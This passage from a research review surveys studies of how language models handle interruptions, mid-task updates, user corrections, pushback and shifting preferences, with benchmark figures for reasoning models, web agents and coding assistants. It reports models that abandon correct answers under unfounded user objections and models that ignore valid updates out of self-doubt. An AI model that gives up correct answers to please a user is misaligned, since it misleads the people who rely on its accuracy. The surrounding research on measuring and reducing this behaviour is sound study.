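3. The researchers keep the first 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that reasoning and insert an update that restores the original problem.
4. The model continues from there, and its final answer counts as correct only if it solves the original problem.

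In one changed problem, a triangle has two sides 10 units long and a third side of prime length, and the task is to find the smallest possible perimeter, which is 22. The update shortens the equal sides to 8 units, allows the third to be any whole number, and changes the task to finding the largest perimeter. The third side must be shorter than 16, so the answer is now 8 + 8 + 15 = 31. A model that has nearly finished the first problem has to discard most of its work.

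The project page for *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* lists 1,401 such problems, from school maths to competition maths and programming. GPT-5 wrote the changes and updates, and the researchers checked every one. To test whether models were just recalling well-known answers, the researchers gave them the changed problems without the updates. Almost none of the models' answers matched those of the original problems.

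Accuracy generally fell more when the update arrived later. Late updates reduced it by up to 60% compared with uninterrupted reasoning on the original problem. The pattern was the same when the researchers measured the interruption point by the amount of text written instead of as a percentage.

### Doubting the update

At the 30% point, about 80% of the errors after an update involved what Wu and colleagues call self-doubt, in which the model questions whether the update is right and continues with the old problem. In one case, Qwen3-8B reasoned that the user might have made a mistake in the update, then settled on its earlier answer of 82 instead of the correct answer, 371.

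GPT-5 classified the errors based on the update and the reasoning that followed. Its labels matched the researchers' on 88% of 50 samples, which is good agreement but leaves some uncertainty about the 80% figure. That figure also combines models that differed widely, and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS showed very little doubt. Doubt was more common in maths than in programming.

The way the updates were delivered may have contributed to the doubt. The researchers inserted each one between special tags inside the model's own reasoning. They had told the model beforehand that the user might send updates this way, but the original problem was still in an ordinary user message. OpenAI's order of authority gives no authority to a model's own messages, so a model trained on a similar order would have some reason to trust the user's message over a correction in the middle of its own text.

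A short prompt in the model's voice helped considerably. Before the update, the researchers added a sentence saying that the model had received an update from the user, and after it they added that the model had verified the source and needed to revise its reasoning. This removed the loss on the two easier sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH-500. It only narrowed the gap on competition maths and programming, and Qwen3-8B in particular still had trouble with updates to programming tasks. A reworded version worked about equally well.

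Sending the update as a new user message also did better than the bare tags, though slightly worse than the prompt. This fits the idea that the source of the update matters, but the comparison is imperfect because some models could not reliably resume reasoning after a user message and produced badly formatted answers.

With the prompt, GPT-OSS was about as accurate on programming problems after a late update as after an early one, and its total reasoning never exceeded 110% of the original length. Stopping at 90% and starting over would take about 190%, if the second attempt were as long as the first. Very small models benefited less. Qwen3-1.7B lost up to 75% of its accuracy even on easier problems, where the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions stayed accurate.

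Doubt can be useful, however. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* also inserts text into models' reasoning, but some of that text is irrelevant or misleading. The models usually recovered, and expressions of doubt helped them do so. These interventions did more damage when they came early, unlike updates, which did more damage when they came late. This is probably because an early error can affect everything that follows, while a late update leaves more finished work to undo. Models need to doubt errors as well as accept updates, and Wu and colleagues' prompt helps only with accepting updates. The prompt also states that the model has verified the source when no check has taken place, so it would make a false update just as convincing.

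### Requests to hurry

Users may also interrupt because they need the answer sooner. When Wu and colleagues inserted a request to answer as soon as possible, models usually wrote less and kept their accuracy on easy problems. On harder problems, some stopped reasoning almost immediately, a behavior the researchers call panic.

| Share of the reasoning completed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
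| Competition maths | 27.2% | 30.5% | 18.8% | 11.1% | 4.6% |
| Programming | 5.0% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 6.0% | 4.9% |

*Share of runs in which GPT-OSS-20B panicked, meaning that it ended its reasoning after using less than 1% of the space it had left.*

In a lottery problem, GPT-OSS had already counted 115 winning draws, only one of which won the grand prize, when it was asked to hurry. It set up the right fraction for the probability of the grand prize given a win, but then wrote 1/105 instead of 1/115. Panic lowered accuracy by up to 30%. In one comparison, GPT-OSS-120B panicked in 52.8% of cases and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B in 30.7%.

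Forcing a model to stop reasoning didn't always save time. On hard problems, models often kept reasoning in the answer itself, which could become ten times longer than usual. In programming tasks, they sometimes put this reasoning in code comments.

The main tests used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the researchers needed to stop a model and edit its reasoning. Each conversation contained one request and one interruption. The researchers also tested GPT-5.4-Mini with its normal reasoning switched off and replaced by written-out reasoning. It also showed self-doubt and panic, but it was much weaker in this form, so the test provides little evidence of how it handles updates in normal use.

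Outside access has since improved. OpenAI's developer guide describes how an application can send user input to a response that is still in progress. Some models and settings don't support this, and the software returns an error if it can't apply the input. Researchers could use the feature to test closed models with real updates, though they still couldn't choose an exact point in the hidden reasoning.

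### Redirecting an agent on the web

An agent that receives an update after it has begun to act must revise its earlier actions as well as its reasoning. Zou and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University. The agent has already entered a starting point on a map website when the user asks it to start from Randyland, an art museum, instead. In the failed run, the agent leaves the old starting point in the form and reports times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it edits the form and has the site recalculate the routes before answering. An agent could acknowledge the update in both runs, so a recovery rate like the one in AgentChangeBench might not distinguish the two.

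Zou and colleagues used 165 tasks on copies of websites such as an online shop and a discussion forum. They first ran each task without an interruption to see how many actions it took. They then replayed the run up to a certain point, usually 60% of the way through, inserted the update and let the agent continue. Instead of averaging recovery times, they report a success curve:

SR(k) = tasks completed within k actions after the update ÷ all tasks

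A task that the agent never completes stays in the denominator, which avoids the problem of infinite recovery times.

| Model | Within 10 actions | Within 30 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 38% |

*Approximate success after the user adds a requirement.*

Most agents that adapted did so within about ten actions, and allowing more helped little. The three open models, from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, succeeded only 23–30% of the time within 30 actions. Zou and colleagues didn't run the same tasks with the full request given at the start, so these figures don't show how much of the failure the interruption caused.

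The effect of a late update differed between models.

| Model | After 20% of the run | After 40% | After 60% | After 80% | No update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47.3% | 55.8% | 54.5% | 57.0% | 13.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.3% | 44.2% | 41.2% | 42.4% | 13.3% |

*Share of tasks completed, by when the update arrived.*

Unlike the models that Wu and colleagues interrupted during reasoning, Opus did better when the update came later. Zou and colleagues suggest that large models can reuse their progress and repair only what the update affects. Much of the early work on a website is finding the right page, and that work often remains useful after an update, whereas a changed number in a maths problem can invalidate every later step.

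They also conclude that smaller models do worse with late updates, but the evidence for this is weak. The results for Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.1 are identical on every website at the 40%, 60% and 80% points, which looks like a copying error. Haiku's figure at the 60% point is 27.9%, but the success curve shows about 38%. Sonnet's decline of about five points between the earliest and the latest update is a difference of eight tasks.

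Adding a requirement hardly changed the average number of actions, but the models wrote more text, about 1,700 more tokens per task for Haiku and 138 more for Opus. The increase was usually largest on tasks the agent would have failed either way, where it kept planning without getting closer to the goal.

In another test, the agents received up to three updates that added, corrected or removed details. Opus completed 5.5% of tasks with no updates, 21.2% with one, 36.4% with two and 41.8% with three. Each update contained information the agent needed, so the increase doesn't show that interruptions help. DeepSeek-V3.1 fell from 21.2% with two updates to 20.6% with three. Zou and colleagues think the last update may have interfered with the earlier ones, though the drop is only one task.

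### How coding assistants deliver messages sent during a task

In deployed assistants, part of the delay comes before the model receives the message. GitHub's *Steering and queueing*, part of the documentation for building applications on its Copilot agent, describes two ways to deliver a message while the agent is busy. A steering message joins the current task, and a queued message waits until the agent has finished. GitHub recommends steering for corrections, such as a different login method, and queueing for additional jobs, such as writing tests.

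GitHub's software adds a steering message to the conversation just before the next model call, after any tool call in progress finishes. If the agent completes the whole task before the software can deliver the message, the message moves to the front of the queue. The agent might then have to undo work that it could have avoided.

Claude Code works similarly. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a user can type a correction while the agent is running tools, and the model reads it when those calls finish, before its next step. Pressing Escape instead cancels the running call. If the agent starts a ten-minute set of tests and the user notices after one minute that it has been editing the wrong file, a typed correction would normally wait nine minutes, however quickly the model responds after reading it. Anthropic's *Interactive mode* describes a third option, a key that sends waiting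 messages immediately. Where possible, it moves the running tests into the background, so they can continue while the model reads the correction.

Other assistants offer the same choice with different defaults. In the command-line version of OpenAI's Codex, Enter sends a message into the current turn and Tab saves it for the next one (Vaughan, 2026, *Mid-Turn Steering in Codex CLI*). Replit (*Message queue*) and Kiro (*Queue steering*) both make steering the default, and Kiro's agent picks up the message at the next safe point. The command-line version of GitHub's Copilot has no separate queue and treats every message sent during a task as steering (*Steer agents*).

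Users can easily confuse messages that reach an agent while it works with messages that wait until its turn ends. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), OpenAI's February announcement of a new coding model, says that people can steer the model while it works without losing context. But in *A practical Codex app Steer workflow*, a user reports that a steering message took effect only after the current turn had ended. That is one person's experience, and the app may have changed since. In *Cursor's queued message doesn't work well with Codex models*, a user of the coding program Cursor reported the delay as a fault. The reply explained that queued messages are supposed to wait for the end of the turn, and that a different key sends them immediately.

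These delivery methods resemble Zou and colleagues' experiment more than Wu and colleagues'. Copilot's model receives the correction as a new user message between actions, without an interruption to its reasoning, so there should be less reason to doubt where it came from. The problem in the Randyland example remains, because files and web forms still contain work done under the old request. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it and can restore that copy, but it can't reverse changes to outside systems such as a live database.

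Delivering an update to a working agent is also only useful if the user knows when to step in. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that an agent should recognise important decisions during a task and show them to the user before making them. It finds that current coding agents support this only weakly. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, agents seldom stopped to ask for clarification, so developers mostly had to notice a wrong direction for themselves. GitHub warns that sending many corrections in quick succession can make the work worse, and suggests stopping the agent and starting again when the direction changes substantially.

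## Recovering after the user points out a mistake

A model should change its answer when the user points out a real mistake and keep it when the user is wrong. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models use valid corrections. The feedback came from a model that had the correct answer, which few users would have. Accuracy rose, but after ten attempts it was still lower than it would have been if the models had fully used the feedback.

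### Feedback from a model that has the answer

Each question goes through a loop:

1. The tested model answers the question.
2. If the answer is wrong, GPT-4.1 mini receives the correct answer, all earlier attempts and, where one exists, a worked solution. It explains what went wrong without revealing the answer.
3. A program masks the correct answer if it appears in the explanation anyway.
4. The tested model tries again, with all its failed attempts and the feedback on them in its input.

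The loop ends when the model answers correctly or after ten rounds. The nine tasks cover maths problems, trivia, multiple-choice questions and two kinds of five-digit multiplication. Jiang and colleagues tested three Llama models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning. All of these models are now outdated.

Accuracy typically rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. Even the best models ended below the target, which is the accuracy of an ideal model that uses all the feedback, with an allowance for poor feedback. They fell short by 15–25% on AIME 2024, a maths competition, and by 3–8% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the first gap amounts to between five and seven problems.

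Detailed feedback helped much more than simply saying that an answer was wrong. Llama 4 Maverick solved 22 of the 30 AIME problems with GPT-4.1 mini's explanations and 14 without them. On GPQA, it reached 96.5% with explanations and 85.9% without. The lower GPQA score is surprising because each question has four options, so a model that never repeats a rejected option must be right by the fourth attempt. Models often kept returning to the same one or two options instead.

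### Why wrong answers persist

Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, classify the problems that Claude 3.7 never solved in four of the tasks. Depending on the task and the version of Claude, o4-mini attributed 63–100% of these failures to Claude not using clear and accurate feedback. Most of the others involved bad feedback. In one legal question, GPT-4.1 mini repeatedly stated in its feedback that an insurer's duty to pay depended on the customer's premiums, which led the tested model away from the right answer.

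The team calls the main category "feedback resistance", but a model may accept an explanation and still be unable to apply it. In one of the multiplication tasks, models had to calculate as if the numbers were in base 16. None got more than 20% right after ten rounds, which looks more like a lack of skill than a refusal to change.

Some resistance to feedback may even be reasonable. One question asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution (the Green Revolution). Llama 4 Scout chose wheat, citing the high-yielding varieties developed by Norman Borlaug. GPT-4.1 mini told it to look for the crop that had come first but gave no evidence against wheat, so Scout chose wheat again. Borlaug's wheat was in fact one of the revolution's early successes.

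The team tested four possible causes and found no support for any of them. Models that were more confident in their first answer, measured by the average probability of its tokens, were not worse at correcting themselves. The familiarity of the subject, measured by Wikipedia page views, had no consistent relationship with correction. Problems with more reasoning steps were hardly more likely to stay unsolved, and different models got stuck on different questions, so a few impossible questions don't explain the failures. These tests look for correlations, so they make the four explanations less likely but don't rule them out. Another possible cause is the list of failed attempts that came with every new try. In the split tasks, Zheng and colleagues raised accuracy by deleting a model's earlier replies.

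Changing how the model samples its answers helped a little. Jiang and colleagues first raised the temperature by 0.15 each round, which made answers more varied but hardly more accurate. They then also had the model write 25 answers per round, discarded those it had already tried, and picked one of the rest at random. This produced clear gains for both Llama 4 models, though their accuracy still fell short of the target. On multiple-choice questions, some of the gain comes from ruling out wrong options, which doesn't require the model to understand the feedback.

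### A user whose patience runs out

EvolIF, a test introduced in *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2026), ends a conversation after repeated failures, because a real user is unlikely to explain the same mistake ten times. Both the constraints and the topic change during its 150 conversations. In one example, the user asks for a teenagers' guide to reviewing books, with a quotation at the start, and then asks for exactly three bullet points. After moving on to a video game, the user returns to the guide and asks for five points instead.

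Patience starts at three. Each answer that breaks any active requirement lowers it by one, and each fully correct answer restores it to three. The conversation ends when patience reaches zero.

| Turn | All active requirements satisfied? | Patience afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 3 |
| 2 | No | 2 |
| 3 | Yes | 3 |
| 4 | Yes | 3 |
| 5 | No | 2 |
| 6 | No | 1 |
| 7 | No | 0 |

Endurance is the number of turns the model keeps going, which is seven here. Stability is the share of turns that are fully correct. Three of the seven were, so stability is 3 ÷ 7, or 43%. Recovery is the share of failures that the model follows with a correct answer. Turns 2, 5 and 6 were failures with another turn after them, and only turn 2 was followed by a correct answer, so recovery is 1 ÷ 3, or 33%. Jia and colleagues calculate stability and recovery for each conversation and then average them.

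| Model | Turns | Fully correct turns | Recovery | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 14.1 | 29.09% | 66.40% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.4 | 11.4 | 27.50% | 60.81% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 24.29% | 54.54% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 9.5 | 5.5 | 16.01% | 46.03% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 3.9 | 19.05% | 39.37% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 15.79% | 38.56% |

*Averages per conversation for six of the ten models.*

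GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 5.59 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro on stability. No model reached 30% on recovery, and Jia and colleagues conclude that poor recovery is a main reason conversations end early.

The low recovery scores are partly due to how the test ends. Every conversation finishes with three failures in a row, and the first two always count as failed recoveries. A model that gives thirty correct answers and then fails three times scores zero for recovery. If it also fails twice earlier and corrects itself immediately each time, it scores only 50%. GPT-5 averaged about five failures per conversation, including the three that ended it.

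Even so, the failures come in clusters. GPT-5 succeeded on 73% of its answers overall. If each answer had an independent 73% chance of success, three failures in a row would take almost 70 turns to appear on average, but they appeared after 19. The model may have kept making the same mistake, or the later turns may have been harder because constraints had built up. When required to use a keyword an exact number of times, several of the weaker models did so in only about 10% of cases. If such a requirement stays active, these models will probably fail several turns in a row even if they are good at recovering.

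Jia and colleagues also varied the user's patience and added up the share of constraints satisfied at each turn. When patience increased from one to three, GPT-5's total rose from 7.0 to 17.1 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 2.0 to 5.2. They conclude that models that recover well benefit disproportionately from a patient user, but GPT-5 didn't benefit more in relative terms, since its total grew 2.4-fold and Llama's grew 2.6-fold.

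After a model makes a mistake, EvolIF's simulated user always sends the next request in the script without pointing the mistake out. EvolIF therefore measures whether models get back on track unprompted, and can't show how they respond to a correction.

### The same repair with and without a complaint

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested how much a user's complaint helps models revise an answer. They had models revise the same answers with and without the complaint, using 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. They excluded personal preferences, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan, which adds a requirement but doesn't mean the original recipe was wrong. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then decided whether each revision resolved the complaint.

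Gemini 3 Flash resolved 70% of the complaints when asked only to improve its answer, and 89% when it received the feedback. The much smaller Qwen3-8B resolved 26% without the feedback and 53% with it.

These results are compatible with Jiang and colleagues' finding that models don't make full use of feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measure how much feedback adds to what a model can do alone, while Jiang and colleagues measure how far the model remains from the best possible result. Feedback cut the share of complaints that Gemini left unresolved from 30% to 11%, a reduction of nearly two-thirds. For Qwen3-8B, the reduction was little more than a third. Real users can also state the answer, as in "No, I said Tuesday, not Thursday", whereas Jiang and colleagues masked it.

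The figures for real conversations are uncertain, because the judge often disagreed with a human annotator about whether a revision had resolved the complaint. Agreement was 0.24 on a scale where zero is chance and one is perfect. It was 0.81 on a second set of answers, in which the researchers had planted errors. One type of planted error removes a crucial detail. For example, a database command that should delete only inactive users loses that condition and deletes every user.

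| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | +3.4 | +10.3 |
| What is wrong | +6.3 | +16.7 |
| How to fix it | +9.3 | +31.6 |

*Share of planted errors repaired without feedback, and the gain in percentage points from each kind of feedback.*

Users therefore get the best results when they say how to fix the mistake, if they know. Saying only "wrong" still helped on average, but not with every kind of error. When the planted error swapped cause and effect, this feedback lowered Gemini's repair rate from 84.8% to 79.6%, although this comparison covers only about 100 answers.

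Comparisons of overall quality can also miss successful repairs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected the real complaints that Gemini 3 Flash had resolved with feedback but not without it, and asked the judge which of the two revisions was better overall. The judge preferred the one that resolved the complaint 34% of the time. It seemed to favour stylistic changes over corrections to the content, so such a comparison could wrongly suggest that feedback doesn't help.

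### Objections to a right answer

Jiang et al. and Don-Yehiya et al. both reward a model for acting on feedback. But users are sometimes wrong, and a model that always gives way will then replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou et al., 2026) measured both behaviours in four small open models, using questions about facts and common misconceptions, claims to verify, and maths problems.

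If the model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one without giving a reason and asked, "Are you sure?" If the first answer was wrong, the model received a reference note with relevant evidence. In one version, the user presented the note's content as their own opinion.

| Model | Gives up a right answer | Corrects a wrong answer, given the note | Corrects it, given the same content as the user's opinion |
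|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Llama-3.2-3B was the best at accepting valid corrections and the worst at resisting false ones, while Qwen3-8B was the reverse, so their ranking depends on which behaviour is tested. The models also used the same evidence less when it was presented as the user's opinion. Not all of the low correction rates reflect resistance to correction. On the questions about misconceptions, models corrected only 7–17% of their wrong answers, possibly because the notes, taken from Wikipedia pages, didn't always settle the question.

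### Why one rate of compliance is misleading

Suppose two models each change 30 of 100 answers after an objection. The first corrects 30 mistakes, and the second gives up 30 right answers. Both have a compliance rate of 30%, but one is now 30 points more accurate and the other 30 points less. What happens to accuracy depends on three numbers:

accuracy afterwards = a × (1 − g) + (1 − a) × r

For 304 questions about cause and effect, *CausalT5k* (2026) reports the share of first answers that are right (*a*), the share of right answers the model gives up (*g*), and the share of wrong answers it corrects (*r*).

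| Model | Accuracy before and after the objection | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% → 87.2% | 100.0% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% → 84.5% | 64.9% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98.0% → 61.5% | 33.3% | 37.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% → 27.3% | 100.0% | 75.2% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 81.6% → 20.7% | 5.4% | 75.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected all of its mistakes, of which there were only about ten, but abandoned three-quarters of its many right answers. GPT-3.5 also corrected all its mistakes and ended with the highest accuracy, largely because it had started with so many mistakes to correct. Accuracy after the objection is therefore no better a measure of judgement than the compliance rate.

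Giving up a right answer is also easier than correcting a wrong one, because a correction requires finding the right answer. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), a chemistry model abandoned 22–32% of its right answers when told that they were wrong, but corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. When wrong answers are hard to fix, even a model that is equally likely to change right and wrong answers after an objection will lose accuracy.

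Some tests of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, count valid corrections as failures. *FIGS* (2026) reran one such test and found that 9 of the 40 answers the test flagged were valid corrections.

Two Claude models reached changed answers in different ways. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked models to follow two counters through a series of calculations and say whether one of them ended above a threshold. They then replayed each conversation with and without a line of pushback, to avoid counting answers that would have changed anyway as an effect of the pushback.

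When the user mildly disputed the answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 65 percentage points more often than right ones. It usually redid the calculation. Without an objection, 15% of its replies showed working, but under most of the polite objections 70–91% did, and at least 85% of those replies ended with the right answer.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was 16.5 points more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one when the user stated the opposite view. In one case, it had correctly worked through 54 rounds of a calculation. After the user disagreed, it wrote that it would recalculate, but it showed no working and gave a new, wrong value. Huang and Zhang ran both models without extended reasoning. With it, Haiku might have checked its work more often.

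The wording of the objection also matters. On moral questions, Huang and Zhang compared users who stated the opposite view with users who only disputed the answer. The models that shifted most in response to one were not generally those that shifted most in response to the other. GPT-5 mini, for example, moved by 38 points when the user stated a fairly confident opinion but by only 5 when the user mildly disputed its answer. Huang and Zhang didn't score the answers as right or wrong, so we can't tell from these shifts whether a model should have changed its view.

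### Training models to resist pressure

Training a model to resist false objections can make it ignore valid ones. Ma and colleagues used preference training to teach models to keep a right answer under pressure. On the fact-checking task, the share of right answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave up fell by 33 points, but the share of wrong answers it corrected when given evidence also fell, by 54 points. When the model was trained to accept evidence instead, the share of mistakes it corrected on maths problems rose by 15 points, but the share of right answers it gave up rose by 12 points.

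Training on both kinds of example reduced the problem without removing it. For each of the four models, the two abilities still didn't improve together on at least one of the four sets of questions. Qwen3-8B did worst. It already resisted pressure well, and training it specifically to resist made it give up more right answers on all four sets. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same components inside the models contribute to both behaviours, which may explain why changing one behaviour so often affects the other.

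A method that treats the user's opinion and the evidence separately has done better. In *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) first have the model quote the parts of its input that contain unsupported pressure and the parts that contain relevant information. Their software then reduces the influence of the first and increases that of the second while the model writes its answer, without changing the model's weights. When a user's claim conflicted with a supplied passage, the share of answers that followed the passage rose from 44.0% to 58.2%, and the share that followed the user fell from 22.5% to 5.5%.

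In this test, the answer in the conflicting passage counts as correct even though the researchers deliberately made it false. A model that correctly rejected the passage would lose points. He et al. also exclude questions the model initially got wrong, so their results don't show whether the method would help it correct a real mistake.

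## Preferences that shift without a clear instruction

Suppose a user tells an assistant that they are vegetarian and, some weeks later, asks it to add grilled salmon to Friday's dinner order. The assistant should place the order, but it is harder to decide what to suggest the next time the user wants dinner ideas, because they may have changed their diet, made an exception or ordered for a guest. Unlike a stated rule such as a word limit, which holds until a message changes or cancels it, a preference can change without any such message, so the assistant has to infer the change from remarks and choices that could have other explanations.

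| What the salmon meant | Keep suggesting vegetarian dishes | Ask first | Start suggesting fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user now eats fish | Leaves out dishes they would like | Right, after one question | Right |
| The user made an exception | Right | Right, after a needless question | Suggests food they don't want |
| The salmon was for a guest | Right | Right, after a needless question | Suggests food they don't want |

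The best choice depends on how likely each explanation is and how much each mistake matters. Let p be the probability that a long-standing vegetarian now eats fish. Suppose that wrongly leaving out fish carries a penalty of 1, wrongly suggesting it carries a penalty of 3, and asking carries a penalty of 0.2. The expected penalty is then p for keeping the old preference, 3 × (1 − p) for switching, and 0.2 for asking. Keeping is best when p is below 20%, switching is best when p is above about 93%, and asking is best in between. One salmon order might put p at 10%, so the assistant should keep the old preference. Three orders might put p at 60%, so the assistant should ask.

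### An early test with changed requests

*Exploring Conversational Adaptability* (Chen and Huang, 2025) tests a simpler case, in which the user states a new preference but may not say that it replaces the old one. Chen and Huang built 8,001 conversations from a collection of dialogues about travel and bookings. In one, the user asks for a college to visit, then begins the next message with "In fact" and asks for a park. Several turns later, the user asks which type of attraction they are interested in, and the model should answer only "park". In a second version, the user also says that the college was a mistake.

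| What the user says | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original request, never changed | 92.8% | 88.8% |
| New value only | 66.5% | 72.6% |
| New value, and that the old one was a mistake | 76.0% | 80.1% |

*Correct answers, by majority vote over five runs.*

The second version also contains an assistant reply confirming that it has updated its memory, so the user's wording may not account for the whole improvement. Some of the failures are understandable, since a visitor might want to see both a college and a park. Both models are also long outdated. The wording mattered most when the correction was short. GPT-3.5 scored 50.5% when the user said only "In fact, park" and 76.9% when the user also rejected the college.

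### What people want when a preference is in doubt

In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) tested how models choose between acting on a preference, asking about it and updating it. Their benchmark has 25,006 turns in five languages, with 250 invented users who each return for 10 to 14 sessions. At each turn, the relevant preference is established, uncertain or revised.

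One of the users, Beverley, normally books three-star hotels, so that preference is established. It becomes uncertain when she writes, while planning a reunion, that they "might push the boat out a bit" but haven't decided. By the next session, her preference has moved to four stars, and a plan priced for three-star rooms would be out of date. "Revised" has a narrower meaning here than a revision in which the user states a new value. Once Beverley asks for four stars, the new preference counts as established.

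To find out which replies people prefer, the team showed annotators 500 conversations with replies that used different strategies.

| Strategy | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the known preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Ask for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Check whether the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Offer several options | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
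| Acknowledge the change and update | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

*Share of annotators' choices.*

When a preference was in doubt, few people wanted the assistant simply to act on it, but they had no clear favourite among the alternatives. Dey and colleagues therefore count asking, checking and offering options as suitable strategies for an uncertain preference. For a revised preference, they also count updating as suitable.

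### Choosing a good reply and writing one

The team tested eight models in two ways. In the first, the model chose from four replies, two of which used a suitable strategy. In the second, it wrote its own reply, and a panel of judge models identified the main strategy.

| Model | Choosing: established | Uncertain | Revised | Writing: established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
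| GPT-5.4 | 95 | 90 | 91 | 90 | 62 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91 | 87 | 89 | 77 | 45 | 66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92 | 84 | 85 | 85 | 35 | 52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89 | 79 | 80 | 84 | 34 | 48 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84 | 75 | 76 | 75 | 22 | 24 |
| Average of all eight | 90.3 | 82.4 | 83.5 | 83.1 | 36.9 | 47.9 |

*Percentage of replies with a suitable strategy.*

In the models' own replies, the average score fell by 46 percentage points when a preference became uncertain and by 35 when it was revised. The paper's abstract gives this range as 35–46%. When the models chose among replies instead, they lost only seven or eight points. The tests aren't equally hard, since random picks would score 50% in the choice test. The team also kept only turns where another model, playing the user, had ranked both suitable replies above both unsuitable ones, which probably made the choice easier.

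There is better evidence that the models can write suitable replies but don't select a suitable strategy on their own. When the instructions named one, the models used it in about 95% of turns. Without such instructions, they mostly acted on the old preference, which was the main strategy in 83% of replies when the preference was established, 59% when it was uncertain and 52% when it was revised.

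Many replies combined strategies, for example by suggesting three-star hotels and then asking whether Beverley wanted something better. Such a reply may be good, but it fails if the judges consider the suggestion its main part. Even when a reply needed only one suitable strategy anywhere in it to pass, the average was only about 48% for uncertain preferences and 55% for revised ones.

A suitable strategy doesn't guarantee that the user likes the reply, since some users just want a direct answer. When the user's preferences were uncertain, the simulated user accepted 66% of Claude Opus 4.7's replies and 52% of GPT-5.4's, although GPT-5.4 used a suitable strategy more often.

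### Why prompting failed and training helped

Dey and colleagues tried five ways of improving the replies without training.

| Method | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain when to use each strategy | −0.8 | +3.0 | +3.5 |
| State whether each preference is established, uncertain or revised | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| Ask the model to reason step by step first | −1.5 | +2.7 | +3.4 |
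| Give worked examples | −3.4 | +3.5 | +4.7 |
| Write five replies and keep the best | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.8 |

*Change in the share of replies with a suitable strategy, in percentage points.*

Instructions, reasoning and examples made the models somewhat more cautious, even when the preference was settled and caution was unnecessary. Giving them only the correct label had almost no effect. Having them write five replies didn't help much either, which suggests a model usually takes the same approach each time. None of the five methods combined the correct label with an explanation of how to respond to it, so a better prompt might still work.

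Simple classifiers could identify the state of the preference from the internal activity of four open models with 80.5% accuracy (33.3% by guessing), and the strategy the model would use in its reply with 70.0% accuracy (20% by guessing). But the two signals were almost unrelated, and strengthening or removing the preference signal hardly changed the replies. The models seem to represent that a preference is in doubt without using this to choose a response.

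The team therefore trained the same four models to connect the two. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded suitable, well-written and acceptable replies. A further term rewarded the model when the strategy a classifier read from its first few words matched what people prefer in that state:

reward = average of the three reply scores − 0.1 × KL(strategies read from the model, strategies people chose)

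KL divergence, like the Jensen–Shannon divergence in Intent-OPSD, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. When a preference is uncertain, the model loses reward if its internal activity suggests it will act on the old value.

Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of suitable replies from 48.0% to 55.5%, and the extra term raised it to 65.5%. With the extra term, the simulated user accepted 48.0% of replies, up from 43.5%. The method also carried over better to new users, with the gap in acceptance between users like those in training and the benchmark's users shrinking from 7.5 to 5.0 points. The trained models have only 7 to 12 billion weights, and the simulated user still found more than half of their replies unacceptable.

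### Temporary exceptions and lasting changes

An assistant can also wait to see whether a new choice is repeated. Lim, Li and Stein (2026), in *AdaHome*, took this approach with a smart-home assistant that runs a small language model on a home computer. When someone says "movie night", AdaHome looks up what that person chose after similar commands and gives each past choice a weight:

weight = similarity³ × e^(−0.1 × days since the choice)

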